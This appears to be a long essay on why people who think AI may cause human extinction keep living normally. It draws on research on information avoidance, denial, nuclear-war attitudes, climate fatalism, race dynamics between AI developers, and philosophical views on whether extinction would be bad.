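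The parallel is limited because a genetic test gives a definite answer about one person, while an evening of reading about AI leaves most people uncertain. The reading may therefore cause less dread, and it is also less likely to change what they do. The formula also leaves out curiosity, which leads many people to read about AI catastrophe, just as it leads them to read about murders. In another experiment, people paid for information that could not affect their decision.

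### Leaving it to the authorities

People may also stop thinking about a danger because they assume that someone competent is dealing with it. Shepherd and Kay proposed in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012) that this happens in steps. People who find an issue too complex feel helpless and therefore dependent on the government. Depending on a government they distrust is uncomfortable, so they come to trust it more. They then avoid learning about the issue, because what they learn might undermine that trust.

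Their five studies were about energy and the economy. In the first, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental energy sources, in either plain words or technical jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted the government more to manage the technology. They averaged 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.39 for the others. This is strange, since a technology that is harder to understand should be harder to manage.

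In another study, Shepherd and Kay told some of 163 Americans that the country had 240 years of oil left and told the rest that it had 40. In the 40-year group, people who found energy policy complex were more likely to say they would rather not know how bad things were. Complexity made no clear difference in the 240-year group. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, a warning that is both technical and urgent could drive away people who would have listened to a simpler one.

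A study during the recession suggests that boredom doesn't fully explain the avoidance. Shepherd and Kay gave 197 Americans a simple or a complex account of the economy, then asked which articles they would like to read. Among those the recession had hit hardest, the complex account reduced interest in articles with gloomy or ambiguous titles, but not in those with cheerful ones. If the complex account had just bored them, it should have reduced their interest in all three. However, among those least affected, it increased interest in the gloomy articles, which the theory doesn't obviously explain.

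The evidence for the whole sequence is thin. Shepherd and Kay tested it in one study of 58 Canadians, who answered all the questions in one sitting, so the evidence for the order of the steps comes largely from a statistical model. Several of the other results barely reached statistical significance.

Larger studies have also failed to reproduce related findings by Kay. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, tested whether people who feel they have lost control believe more strongly in a God who has it. Kay helped run the study, which had 829 participants in the Netherlands and the United States. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Another entry, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, reports that two Japanese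 experiments in 2026 found no sign of an effect that Kay and others published in 2005. Neither project tested whether people avoid information, but both cast doubt on the theories that Shepherd and Kay started from.

Trust in the authorities also poorly explains why someone who calls extinction likely doesn't think about it. A person who believed the government had AI under control would expect it to prevent the disaster. The theory better fits people who think the danger is serious but expect someone to deal with it in time.

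### Thoughts of death

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that much of human culture exists to protect people from the knowledge that they will die. In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed his argument into terror management theory, which they could test in experiments.

*A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999) describes two defences against thoughts of death. People who are consciously thinking about death push the thought away, or tell themselves that they are healthy and have decades left. Once they have stopped thinking about it, but while the thought still comes easily to mind, they defend their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world more strongly, even though neither is logically related to death. On this theory, someone who picks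 up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might first decide that nothing will happen for a long time, and later feel a little more patriotic or devout.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI. They want to build public pressure for regulation, and argue that warnings of extinction fail partly by reminding people of death. They think much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it", and that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to.

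A large replication failed to reproduce the best-known experimental result behind the theory. In 1994 Greenberg and others asked some Americans to imagine their own deaths and others to imagine watching television. Those who had imagined dying more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this at 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that the organisers developed with advice from several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. In the final analysis the average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the effect is either very small or absent.

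Three supporters of the theory objected that the organisers had not followed their own plan, which the supporters read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. To see how much such choices matter, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data using 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. One of the original researchers had also said they would not have run the study when it took place, between September 2016 and May 2017, because Donald Trump's election might have interfered with Americans' feelings about their country. That is possible, but if an election can hide people's defence against death, that defence would be hard to rely on in explaining how they react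 to AI.

Many Labs 4 tested whether people defend their culture, but someone who changes the subject when they hear about AI is doing something more like pushing the thought away. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. At 22 laboratories in 11 countries, about 3,400 people wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". People who had written about death produced more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain, and did so more when they started the word task immediately than when they first read an article about a renovated hotel.

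Most terror management researchers would expect the opposite, with people suppressing thoughts of death at first and the thoughts returning later. The people in this experiment apparently didn't suppress the thoughts effectively, at least not right after writing about them. But they had agreed to write about dying for a study, and may have behaved differently from someone who comes across the subject unexpectedly.

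Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also fits the theory badly. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and people ranked AI below several other problems, including war, which is at least as strong a reminder of death. They also note that online searches about AI rose sharply in August 2025 after reports that a teenager had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, but people evidently don't avoid every story about AI and death.

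Extinction might still frighten people in a way that ordinary death does not. Many people find comfort in the thought that their children, their country or their work will outlast them, and extinction would take away that comfort too. Participants in the terror management experiments imagined only their own deaths, so the results can't show how people react to this loss.

### A quiet winter in Norway

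The sociologist Kari Norgaard lived in a rural Norwegian community during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 and described it in *Living in Denial* (2011), where she calls it Bygdaby. The snow came about two months late. The ski slopes opened in late December with only artificial snow, and the lake didn't freeze hard enough for ice fishing. People knew about climate change and mentioned it when they chatted about the weather, but they didn't write to the local paper about it, raise it at political meetings or drive less.

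Residents told Norgaard in interviews that climate change made them feel afraid, helpless and guilty. They felt guilty partly because Norway had grown rich from oil. She did not think they lacked information or didn't care. One resident told her, "We live in one way and we think in another." The community also had unwritten rules about conversation. Men were supposed to stay calm and in control, teachers felt they had to keep their pupils hopeful, and political meetings were for local matters. Anyone who talked about climate change at length would have broken one of these rules.

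Norgaard called this socially organised denial and linked it to Cohen's idea of implicatory denial. It differs from the nurse's decision not to read because anyone who breaks the silence faces some embarrassment. PauseAI suggests something similar about AI. Its page says that people learn what is normal from their friends and online feeds, and that seeing everyone talk about other things crowds out what they privately care about.

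Norgaard's fieldwork shows in unusual detail how people can know something and keep it out of their daily lives. It can't show how much of the inaction came from the silence, since she studied one community in one winter. The residents may also have thought, correctly, that driving less in Bygdaby would not bring back the snow. Some may have left the problem to the Norwegian government because it was already acting, with a tax on carbon dioxide since 1991.

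After Coxon resigned in September 2026, people who rarely discussed AI began questioning friends who wrote about it. This is roughly what would happen if similar manners had kept them quiet until a public event made AI an acceptable subject. But people also talk more about anything in the news, so their sudden interest doesn't show that they had been holding back.

### How people lived with the bomb

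Warnings of nuclear war are the closest precedent for the AI warnings. Nuclear war threatened nearly everyone, people had to rely largely on experts to know how bad it would be, and ordinary citizens could do little except vote and protest.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could see the dead and dying around them and understood what had happened. He came to call this psychic numbing. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with Richard Falk, he applied the idea to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion but lived with the threat of one. He thought they led a double life, knowing that everything could end at any moment but carrying on as if it couldn't.

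Hiroshima survivors had overwhelming feelings to shut off, but someone in Ohio forty years later may never have had such feelings about nuclear war, so applying the idea of numbness to both is a big step. Lifton describes the double life well, but his description doesn't show that numbness caused it.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on ordinary people in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). She described the typical American as someone who thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, expected to die if it came, and seldom worried about it. The typical American also favoured a freeze on both sides' weapons but did nothing to help achieve one. Antinuclear activists thought about the danger more often and were more confident that citizens could help prevent nuclear war.

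People who think a nuclear war is unlikely have an ordinary reason not to worry about it, so most of the lack of worry can be explained without a theory of numbing. But Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984, reported polls in which 38% of Americans, and half of those under 30, expected an all-out nuclear war within ten years. Far fewer ever joined a protest. Those who expected a war and went on planning their careers are the relevant precedent for people who now call extinction by AI likely, but a review of typical attitudes gives little information about what they felt.

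On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The broadcast was a rough test of whether numbness had kept people passive. If it had, two hours of burned towns and dying families should have had a large effect. William Adams and his colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found very little change in opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film among those that mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study of viewers by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. But that study was about attitudes, and it is much easier to change people's attitudes than to get them to protest.

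Seventeen months before the film, up to a million people gathered in New York for the largest antinuclear protest in American history. A public that Lifton considered numb could evidently mobilise without it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima at school, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Most viewers already had some idea of what a nuclear attack would do, which might explain why the film changed so few opinions. People have no such memories of an AI catastrophe, so a vivid film about AI could have more effect than the comparison suggests.

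### Simpler reasons for carrying on

Someone who skips an article about AI to read about football may not be avoiding the subject. Everyone has limited attention, and they may simply prefer football. Golman and colleagues use the term "active" avoidance only for people who know that the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. Even in medicine, people who don't collect their test results often give reasons other than fear. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Only 23% of those who didn't return said fear was the reason, or about 4% of everyone who took a test. Some of the others may have been hiding their fear, perhaps even from themselves, but many were probably just busy.

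Others may have more pressing problems. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, AI also ranked below unemployment and mental health, which already affect many people's lives. But poorer respondents were considerably more concerned than average about AI's negative effects, the opposite of what we would expect if money troubles crowded out worry about AI. They may well have seen AI as a pressing problem because they were thinking of their jobs rather than extinction.

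People who call extinction likely may not believe it in any lasting way. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed their answers back and forth that he concluded a large share had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. If a quarter of voters call extinction likely only because a pollster asked, they have no frightening belief to avoid. This explanation may apply to more people than any of the others.

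Another response is to accept that people avoid the subject and argue that they are right to. The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance* distinguishes between people who stay ignorant because learning takes effort and those who do so because knowing would be bad for them. Golman and colleagues don't consider it inherently irrational to avoid information that would make one unhappy. A nurse who can't affect AI gains nothing from losing sleep over it, and a friend who told her to go for a walk instead would be giving reasonable advice.

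Whether a nurse should take the advice not to think about AI risk depends partly on whose lives she counts. If acting on what she reads would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would barely change her own chance of survival, but across eight billion people it would save eight lives on average. Since she has only a one in ten chance of acting, the average falls to 0.8 lives, and most nurses would accept a few bad nights for that. If the true figure is one in a trillion, or if her campaign is as likely to do harm as good, she should avoid the subject. Nobody knows the figure, and if she avoids the subject, she won't learn whether she has underestimated her own influence.

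### How to tell the explanations apart

Very little of the evidence for any of these explanations comes from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues measured how AI ranks against other problems, The Argument's poll compared belief with priorities, and PauseAI and Meindertsma reported what people had said or done around them. None of this shows why people carry on. The experiments on avoidance, trust and thoughts of death concerned diseases, investments, oil, recessions and people's own mortality, and Norgaard studied the climate. Those findings suggest what to look for in people who hear about AI, and each explanation predicts something different:

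| Why people carry on | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| They dread knowing more | Some give up money to avoid reading about AI, and fewer do so once they have something useful to do |
| They trust the authorities | They avoid bad news about how the government is handling AI, but not good news |
| Talking about it would break a social rule | They read about it alone and stay quiet in company until someone else raises it |
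| Their attention is limited | They avoid equally long articles on harmless subjects just as often |
| They have more pressing problems | They pay more attention to AI when those problems ease |
| They had no real opinion | They often give a different answer when a pollster asks again |

How people plan their lives would be a less useful test of whether they believe what they tell pollsters. People who call extinction likely may save as much for old age as everyone else because they don't believe their own answer, but they could also believe it and plan as if it were false. The people who never took the Huntington's test knew their risk was real and still planned as if they were healthy. Saving for old age is also sensible for anyone who thinks there is a fair chance of reaching it.

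Researchers could easily adapt the herpes experiment to AI. They could first ask people how likely they think extinction by AI is, and ask again a month later to find those with a stable opinion. They could then offer everyone $10 to read two pages, choosing at random whether the pages explain the case for AI catastrophe or the history of concrete. If people who consistently call extinction likely refuse the AI pages more often than the concrete ones, they are probably avoiding the subject. If they accept both equally often, dread probably isn't what keeps them from thinking about AI. A third group could get the AI pages with a promise that the last paragraph describes something they can do about the danger. If fewer of them refuse, as with the patients who had a treatment available, that would suggest that people avoid the subject partly because they think they can't help.

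## Concluding that nothing can be done

Someone who says that nothing can be done about AI catastrophe may hold any of three beliefs. The first is certain doom, the belief that AI will kill everyone whatever people try. The second is collective powerlessness, the belief that people could prevent the catastrophe by not building superintelligence, but companies and governments will never manage to hold back. The third is personal powerlessness, the belief that others may well prevent the catastrophe, but one's own help would make no difference.

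The belief that humanity is powerless needs a different reply from the belief that one is personally powerless. A workable treaty would refute the first, but a nurse who held the second could welcome the treaty and still be right that she had no part in it. Her belief isn't really fatalism either, because she can think the outcome is still open, like a football supporter watching a match at home.

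People can easily slip from believing that the AI industry cannot stop to believing that they can do nothing themselves. The lab employee who told Teslo that "we cannot stop at this point" was talking about the whole industry, but he could have resigned.

### Arguments for certain doom

The usual argument for certain doom is that people won't get a second chance. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, three guests argued that AI safety failures are irreversible. If the first failure may be fatal, nobody can learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error. People also can't contest what an AI does once it is vastly more powerful than they are. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has a plan that could plausibly work.

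These premises are about what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. They give no reason to think someone must build one, which is why the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If". People have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years without a nuclear war, so it is odd that one podcast guest replied that fatalism is unwarranted because AI is not like nuclear weapons.

Some people conclude that doom is certain because they think the future is already fixed, which they take to make effort pointless. Cicero discussed this "lazy argument" in *On Fate*. According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, the doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that calling the doctor may be part of how you are fated to recover.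 Similarly, the future of AI could be fixed and still depend on what people do. To show that doom is certain, someone would have to show that every available course of action fails.

### The race between companies and countries

The belief that people are collectively powerless has better arguments behind it and more influential supporters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where people from the industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." This was partly a prediction about the Senate, where he has a vote. The paper criticises him for letting his belief that AI development is inevitable rule out laws that might slow it.

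The main reason people give for inevitability is competition, since anyone who stops hands the lead to a rival. How far competition makes a race inevitable depends on how dangerous the competitors think the race is. Suppose two countries can each race or pause. If both pause, each gains 50 from slower, safer AI. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 50 on average. But any race may end in a catastrophe, in which case each country loses 1,000 and gains nothing.

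| What the two countries do | Average result for the first country if a race has a 1% chance of catastrophe | Average result if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| The first races, the second pauses | 89 | −10 |
| The first pauses, the second races | −10 | −100 |
| Both race | 39.5 | −55 |

At 1%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have been better off pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, but it does better by pausing if its rival pauses. It should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 43% likely to do the same.

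At 10%, the obstacle is therefore distrust, which inspections and treaties can reduce. The figures are invented, but the pattern is a problem for fatalists. Competition is hardest to stop when governments think the danger is small, but fatalists think it is enormous. To conclude that nothing can be done, they have to claim that governments will never recognise the danger, or will never trust one another enough to act on it.

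That claim may be true. A leader may think that only a rival's AI would be dangerous. Trust is also harder with more competitors. If each of ten companies is 95% likely to keep a promise to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%.

Treaties to restrict dangerous technologies have had mixed results. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals were profitable. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A huge data centre would be easier for inspectors to spot than a germ laboratory, but that advantage shrinks if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

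People make a similar argument about climate change. Lamb and colleagues (2020) classified arguments that accept climate change but justify delay. One class, "surrender", includes the claims that change is impossible and that it is too late, as Altiorem's *Discourses of climate delay* explains. Another class shifts responsibility to others. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, turned the typology into 48 survey items and put them to 1,580 Americans. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they report that only about a third questioned why America should act if countries like China don't, but that this belief had the closest link with opposition to climate policy. They reply that no country will act if each waits for another to go first.

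The reply works less well for AI. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if China does nothing, but a country that stops building AI may not prevent a catastrophe if a rival builds superintelligence anyway. On the other hand, a country can benefit from ignoring a climate agreement, because it can burn cheap coal while others cut their emissions. It would not benefit from building superintelligence first if that killed everyone.

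People may also be too pessimistic about one another. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that Americans estimated that about 43% of the country worried about climate change, when 66% did. Between 79% and 88% of the sample underestimated public concern or support for each major policy. Anyone who assumes that other Americans would oppose slowing AI development is making a similar mistake, since most told CBS News in September 2026 that they wanted it slowed.

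### One letter among a million

People who conclude that they personally can do nothing are much closer to the truth. One ordinary person's effort will almost certainly change nothing, though it can still be worth making.

Suppose a bill would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and Congress will pass it if enough people write letters of support. Nobody knows how many letters it will take, and every number up to a million is equally likely. Each letter then has a one in a million chance of tipping the vote, so its chance of preventing extinction is 0.000001 × 0.01, or one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, each letter would save 80 lives on average. A million letters would together save an average of 80 million lives, which is also 80 per letter.

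The example shows that "my letter will almost certainly make no difference" can be true and still be a poor reason not to write. People act on equally small chances elsewhere. A little over one person dies on American roads for every hundred million miles driven, yet most drivers fasten their seat belts for a one-mile trip.

The example doesn't prove that anyone should write this letter. The one percentage point is made up, and as with the nurse's decision whether to read about AI, the answer changes if the true figure is far smaller or the bill is as likely to do harm as good. The example is also no argument against the view that doom is certain, because if everyone will die whatever Congress does, the bill doesn't lower the risk and the figure of 80 lives falls to zero.

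Multiplying tiny chances by huge numbers can also justify absurd choices. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to save a vast number of lives in exchange for your wallet, and whenever you doubt him, he names a bigger number. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with handing over the wallet. The argument for the letter is less suspicious, because eight billion is the world's actual population and a critic can dispute each step behind the estimated chance of one in a hundred million.

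### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had adopted a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody was on track to solve it. Many people took the post to mean that he was giving up. Publishing it on April Fools' Day added to the confusion, but Yudkowsky later endorsed an explanation that the title was a joke but his pessimism was serious.

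In the post, Yudkowsky told readers to keep working to maximise humanity's log odds of survival, and to think of every increase as a more dignified death. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds the same amount, so raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million adds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

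The first improvement saves 8,000 people on average and the second about 1.3 billion. But a person can't usually choose which of these worlds to live in, and in either one, whatever raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds. Using log odds mainly stops people from treating every small improvement as zero. It can't help someone who is certain of doom, because doubling a chance of zero still gives zero.

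*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no option with a decent chance of success often do nothing, when they should take the best option they have. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a big technology salary on short-term pleasures. They might need a measure such as dignity, which gives them something they can still achieve.

The remedy doesn't suit everyone. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument but calls his framing depressing and demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing player, who should play as if one of them will come. This advice is much the same as Yudkowsky's but focuses on winning. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how people could help besides doing alignment research. Another said the post had brought them to tears and suggested some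 form of mental health support.

Yudkowsky's colleagues did not give up either. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Soares then wrote a book with Yudkowsky. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes Soares as someone who didn't move on when the public did.

### Leaving university and not saving

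Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The same year, *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fearing that AI might kill her before she graduated. Despite these fatalistic-sounding decisions, Soares was campaigning to prevent the catastrophe, and Blair had taken a job at the Center for AI Safety.

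Others have mixed or different reasons. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 considers dropping out or changing subject, but worries mainly about finding a job. According to Fortune, Elon Musk also tells people not to bother saving for retirement, because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity. People can therefore stop saving out of extreme optimism as well as despair.

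Some people make smaller changes. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still saves for retirement, but spends more freely, throws more parties and is moving into AI work. The discussion also includes advice on the best savings account for someone certain the world will end by 2030. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* makes a stronger claim in its title, but only about one organisation.

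Sceptics point to people who believe in doom but haven't changed their lives. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who suspected that a man avoided questions about his savings because his belief in doom had no effect on how he lived. Caplan and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen have made similar challenges. But a serious risk needn't change a savings plan much. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, which cuts an expected return of 5% to about 2.7%. That might justify saving somewhat less. Bloom's argument is stronger against someone nearly certain that the end will come soon.

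Fearing for one's children is different from deciding not to have any. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder reading the AI extinction warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school and stopping in the street. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Anecdotes about fear of AI can't provide a comparable figure, because journalists and forum users choose striking ones. To measure the effect of expecting an AI catastrophe, a researcher would have to compare the savings, enrolment or family plans of people who expect one with those of similar people who don't.

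### People who expect the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026), Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan tested whether expecting the end of the world makes people give up. If it does, those who think the end is near should be least interested in preventing disasters.

The researchers first used six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire about the end of the world. It measures five dimensions of belief: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control one has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

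In the main study, researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

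| Belief about the end of the world | What it went with |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More support for extreme action |
| It will ultimately be good | More tolerance of the risk, and more support for extreme action |

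Nearly a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime, and those who thought the end was near were more willing to support drastic measures. The results for divine causation and personal control suggest that giving up has more to do with who people think controls the end than with how soon they expect it. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause and a good outcome. The researchers could not readily explain why people who thought the end would be good also supported extreme action.

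The study is correlational. The patterns held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but something else could still explain them. Frightening news, for example, might make people both expect the end of the world and want drastic action. Respondents also faced no consequences for supporting martial law in a questionnaire.

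Its application to AI is also limited. Only about a fifth of participants, roughly 280 people, would have answered about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI, according to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026). Billet also told DW that people use "the end of the world" to mean different things, including human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a transformation that leads to utopia, so expecting the end of the world does not always mean being fatalistic about extinction.

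Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey offers little support for this, since people who expected the end soon wanted more action. Research on climate fatalism tests the claim more directly.

### Climate fatalism and willingness to act

Few people seem to think it is too late to do anything about climate change. In December 2025, 9% of Americans thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* classed 11.1% of people aged 50 and over in England as aware of the risk but fatalistic, nearly twice the share who dismissed it. The young may be more fatalistic. In an online survey of 19,520 people in 27 countries in early 2021, described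 in Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late, according to Townsend's *Does the world believe we can solve climate change?* (2022).

*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) claims that doomism has become more common than scepticism in the United States and is the main reason people give for opposing climate action. That is hard to reconcile with YouGov's 9%. Pessimism about governments is far more common, but it doesn't stop people from wanting action. Pew Research Center (2026) found in March that 69% of Democrats expected the United States and other countries to do too little, up from 51% four years earlier. Yet 87% of Democrats wanted more American climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), so most Democrats must hold both views.

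In two cross-national surveys, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who believed climate change is unstoppable changed their personal behaviour less and were less willing to pay for climate action. Those who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to change their behaviour and to be willing to pay. But people who don't want to pay may also find it convenient to believe that paying is useless.

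Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, separated the belief that people can't solve climate change from the belief that they won't. They surveyed 1,310 Americans in 2013, excluding those who were very sure that global warming wasn't happening. People who thought humans couldn't stop it were less likely to support climate policies or to say they would write to officials or sign petitions. People who doubted that others would act were slightly more likely to do these things (the correlations were 0.20 for policy support and 0.14 for political action). Agreeing that one individual makes no difference predicted little once the researchers took these hopes and doubts into account.

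Despair may not explain the result for people who thought humans couldn't stop global warming. They were asked whether it was too late, but also whether humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who thinks warming is natural would agree with that and see no point in regulating carbon dioxide. Agreement with the fatalistic statements also correlated strongly (0.64) with the belief that nature, technology or a higher power would take care of the problem. Many of these "fatalists" were apparently not worried at all, unlike someone who despairs because they expect AI to kill everyone.

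In an experiment with 1,760 Americans, researchers gave some participants a bleak message about climate change before asking about the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The message reduced support among Independents. It said that climate change might soon outpace people's ability to adapt and that a mass extinction was under way, but it didn't say that action was useless, so the experiment may have tested the effects of dread more than those of fatalism.

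Marlon and colleagues' distinction between "can't" and "won't" may be the most useful finding for AI. A campaigner who says governments are doing too little and a lab employee who says nobody can stop are both pessimists, but in the climate survey only the "can't" kind of pessimism was associated with less willingness to act.

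## Regarding human extinction as acceptable

Fatalists usually think extinction would be terrible. Other people respond to the same warning by saying that the end of humanity would be no great loss, or even a good thing. Some of them think humanity deserves it, or that life contains too much suffering. Others say that everyone dies anyway, expect AI to be a worthy successor, or trust a religious promise about the end of the world. These reasons have little in common, and most of them do not support letting an AI kill everyone.

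### Dying out and being gone

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction and a critic of AI successionism, asked in 2025 why it would be bad if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone. The answer depends on distinguishing going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Torres distinguishes three positions on what else matters.

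On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves, and the empty world afterwards does not make it worse. On a further-loss view, the empty world is also bad, because it lacks the happy lives, science, music and jokes that people would otherwise have produced. On a pro-extinctionist view, the world would be better without people, however awful the process of extinction might be.

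Two cases show how the positions differ. In one, an AI kills everyone with engineered viruses. In the other, it persuades everyone by honest argument to stop having children, and the last person dies of old age 120 years later.

| Position | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and the lost years | Not bad |
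| Further-loss | Terrible, and the lost future may be much worse than the deaths | Still a very great loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is terrible, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

Someone who says they wouldn't mind if humans died out may be imagining the second case. The warnings about AI describe the first, which most people in all three camps would want to prevent. To welcome it, a person also has to believe the result would be worth killing eight billion people for, and very few philosophers have defended that view.

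Torres mostly favours the equivalence view. Someone who holds this view can still regard extinction by AI as the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill as many people, even though the view may sound like indifference.

### Guilt, death and suffering

The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group, called humanity a cancer on the living world and urged someone to kill everyone with engineered diseases. This is a rare extreme of what *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* calls Anthropocene anti-humanism, which comes from revulsion at what people have done to nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement shares that revulsion but only asks people to stop having children. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it rejects any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives, so its members have no reason to welcome an AI that would kill people.

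Killing all of humanity because it deserves to die for harming nature would be collective punishment, since newborn babies have done no harm. An environmentalist could argue instead that, whoever is to blame, other species would be better off without us. That may be true if people simply faded away, but an AI that killed people for their resources would probably take the forests' resources too, and it would have no more reason to spare other species than to spare us.

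Others say that everyone dies anyway, so it hardly matters when. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius came close to this in his *Meditations*, where he wrote that the person who lives longest and the person who dies soonest lose the same thing, because the present moment is all anyone has to lose. He was consoling himself about his own death and did not discuss human extinction. As a guide to policy, the argument would also make it pointless to treat children with leukaemia.

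The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the usual explanation of why death is bad in 1970: it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. A five-year-old killed by an AI may lose 80 years of life, and her great-grandmother perhaps three. If the people now alive have another 40 years each on average, an AI that killed them all would destroy about 320 billion years of life.

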